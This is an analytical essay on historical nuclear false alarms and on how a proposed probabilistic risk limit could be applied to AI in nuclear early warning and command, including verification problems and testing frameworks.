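### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the American system dealt with false alarms before modern AI. Staff at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, said that faulty computers or communications might produce false information two or three times a year. The event tree's figure of two false reports a year is therefore plausible for machine errors, though nobody had kept records until June 1980. The figure is far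 too low if it includes ambiguous detections, since officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about 98 a year.

In the same 18 months they held four threat assessment conferences, the next stage, which brings in more senior officers. That is one for every 37 of the earlier conferences, roughly three times the rate of 1 in 100 used in the event tree. The comparison is rough because one of the four followed real Soviet training launches, and a duty officer called another partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, the last stage, which includes the president. But with only four cases, the 95% upper bound on the share of threat assessment conferences that would lead to one is 53%.

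On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer system. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. One of the Archive's documents shows that the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the alarm did not look like a local glitch. But the screens at different sites could not confirm one another, because they all had the same source.

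Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified this attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains everything a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to identify the false alarm. An AI with a direct feed from the sensors might have done better, so the design of the data links matters at least as much as the quality of the model.

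The error of 3 June 1980 was easier to spot. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages formatted like real warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Officers recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, different command posts saw different numbers, and the supposed attack followed no logical pattern. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while the radars track the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. A language model that turned the displays into a fluent summary might have hidden the contradictions that revealed the error.

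Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false information. According to Time, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that there was no chance of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. But Brown also called the situation "very serious". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to call the president about one of the period's warnings when it proved false.

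NORAD changed its messages and added checks. GAO, Congress's auditor, expected the changes to prevent a repeat of these errors, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* later found that false events continued. The system still had faults that were unknown when NORAD made the changes.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

The best-known false alarm took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, during what Chatham House describes as a period of extremely high tension. A satellite system reported the launch of an American missile and then four more. The probable cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds at an angle that occurs only near the autumn equinox.

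The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to use a backup satellite in a different orbit, where the same reflection would be much less likely to cause a false alarm.

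These cases support a human check, but they also support Saltini and Pan's argument that a person's presence is not enough. The officers in 1980 and Petrov in 1983 had evidence that did not depend on the faulty component, and Petrov had good reason to doubt the machine. An operator who had seen an AI give correct answers for ten years would have less reason to doubt it, and might have lost the skill to check its answers. The record may also make people look more reliable than they are, because few historians would have survived to study a false alarm that started a nuclear war.

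### Limits for the weapons themselves

The United States already sets numerical safety limits for its nuclear weapons. The first three in the table come from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* and the other two from the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023).

| Failure | Limit on its probability |
|---|---|
| A weapon detonates prematurely in normal conditions | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
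| A weapon detonates because of an accident such as a plane crash | 1 in a million per accident |
| The weapon's explosive goes off at one point and causes a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |
| A missile's engine ignites accidentally | 1 in 10 million per missile lifetime |
| A fault launches a ground-based missile on its programmed flight | 1 in a trillion per missile lifetime |

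These limits cover faults in the weapon system, not a leader's decision to launch because of a false warning. They also use different units from Saltini and Pan's limit. For an illustrative force of 400 missiles that each last 50 years, the launch limit allows a risk of 1 in 125 billion a year. Saltini and Pan's limit is 12,500 times higher. A country that met both would gain almost nothing by making its missiles safer, because nearly all of the permitted risk would come from false warnings and decisions to launch in response.

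Testing cannot demonstrate probabilities as low as one in a trillion, so engineers rely on simple, independent parts. An American warhead has two switches, called stronglinks, that each open only for a particular pattern of signals. One pattern must come from a person and the other from the weapon's flight. If each switch had a one in a million chance of opening by accident, and the two were independent, the chance of both opening would be one in a trillion. When one AI writes both the warning and the summary, the operators get two accounts that are far from independent.

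### What better AI could gain

AI could also make early warning safer. If a better model reduced false reports from two a year to one every five years, and the operators kept their independent data, the risk in the event tree would fall to 2 in 100 million a year, a fifth of the limit. If the operators instead came to rely on the model and missed half of its errors, the risk would be 1 in a million a year, ten times the limit. There would still be fewer false reports, but the loss of the independent check would outweigh that improvement by a factor of five.

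Rarer errors could make operators less alert. The state could counter this by training them with realistic false warnings, as long as it kept the training data out of the live system, which NORAD failed to do in 1979.

A limit on accidental launches also needs a limit on missed attacks. A system that never raised an alarm would never cause a launch by mistake, but it would be useless. Hart and Goldwater describe the balance between failing to detect launches and overwhelming officers with irrelevant detections as a continuing problem. An AI that reduced false alarms only by ignoring faint signals would just shift the balance towards missed attacks.

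Changes in policy could achieve some of the same gains without AI. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a country fires its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, so leaders may have only minutes to decide. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, though he takes no position on whether to give up such missiles. If a change of policy made leaders 100 times less likely to act on a false warning, the risk estimated from the tree would fall to the limit even if operators missed half the AI's errors. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it. Participants in its workshop also warned that AI meant to give leaders more time could instead encourage them to decide faster.

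### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The historical record is far too short to show that a country meets the limit. No country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the 81 years since 1945. By the rule of three, this shows only that the risk for all countries together is below about 1 in 27 a year. Showing directly that it is below 1 in 10 million a year would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

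The event tree helps because some of its parts are measurable. An air force can count false reports. It could also show that operators miss no more than 1 in 100 false warnings if they caught all 300 in a realistic set of tests. Showing that leaders miss no more than 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 such tests, and a president who knows that a warning is an exercise may not react as in a real crisis. If each of the three safeguards' failure rates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 2 in 10 billion to 2 in 10,000 a year.

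Some paths to a launch may be missing from the tree. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that many other systems feed into them. An intelligence summary written by AI last week could make a false warning look more credible today, without leaders knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan doubts that any current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and would apply the precautionary principle.

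Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They accept that probabilistic methods deal poorly with human error, organisations and safety culture, that regulators still need some fixed requirements and several layers of protection, and that states may find it impossible to quantify the risk with confidence. Even then, they argue, the attempt would have been worthwhile because it would have shown that a promise of human control is inadequate.

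A stronger reply is that comparisons between two designs can be reliable even when the estimate of total risk is not. If operators who rely on the AI fail 50 times as often as before, and the new design doesn't change the other figures, the risk from false reports is 50 times higher, whatever the leaders' failure rate is. Reducing false reports tenfold would not offset that increase. A state could therefore test Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, without knowing the absolute risk.

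### Verification and the level of the limit

Rivals could not easily check each other's estimates. Lin points out that satellites can detect missile silos but not software, and that even inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the running code. A determined state could disguise the code's purpose. Saltini and Pan cite this difficulty against detailed prohibitions, but it also applies to their own limit, because a rival would have to trust secret figures for false alarms and operators' errors.

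The limit may still be useful to each state, whether or not its rivals adopt it, because an accidental launch could bring devastating retaliation. This incentive for caution is weaker for a state that fears losing its missiles to a surprise attack. Saltini and Pan note that such a state may accept more risk from AI in return for speed.

The threshold of 1 in 10 million a year may be too high. Saltini and Pan want each nuclear-armed state to stay below it, but if all nine were exactly at the threshold, the combined risk would be about 1 in 11,000 per century. The threshold is only ten times stricter than the American benchmark for a large radioactive release from one reactor, although a nuclear war could kill vastly more people. If an accidental launch led to a war that killed a billion people, each state at the threshold would account for 100 expected deaths a year. The British line for chemical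 accidents, extended far beyond its intended range, would allow such a war only once in 100 billion years.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that even the lowest achievable risk might be unacceptable to humanity. If so, a state would have to keep AI out of the most dangerous functions or change the policies that make a fast response necessary. Showing that it had met the limit would not justify the remaining risk.

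### Proposals for an assessment framework

The 30 specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging AI in nuclear command. The next month, the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. This was another promise about who is in charge, and it set no limit on risk.

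The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that maintains the warheads, and two Pentagon policy offices write a common risk assessment framework. The Pentagon's main AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. The paper also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons.

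The framework would include tests of how often a model invents information under realistic conditions, using sensitive military data where necessary. It would also include tests of operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on both the AI and its operators. These tests could provide two of the figures missing from Saltini and Pan's event tree: how often the AI raises a false alarm and how often operators accept it. The framework doesn't set a limit for what result would be too dangerous, so it would still need one like Saltini and Pan's.

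The Federation of American Scientists says simple forms of AI already help process early-warning data in the United States. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command systems. The two accounts may differ mainly over whether older, rule-based software counts as AI. Workshop participants thought much of the American system was too old to run modern AI immediately, which gives the government time to set a limit and test operators before it replaces the equipment.
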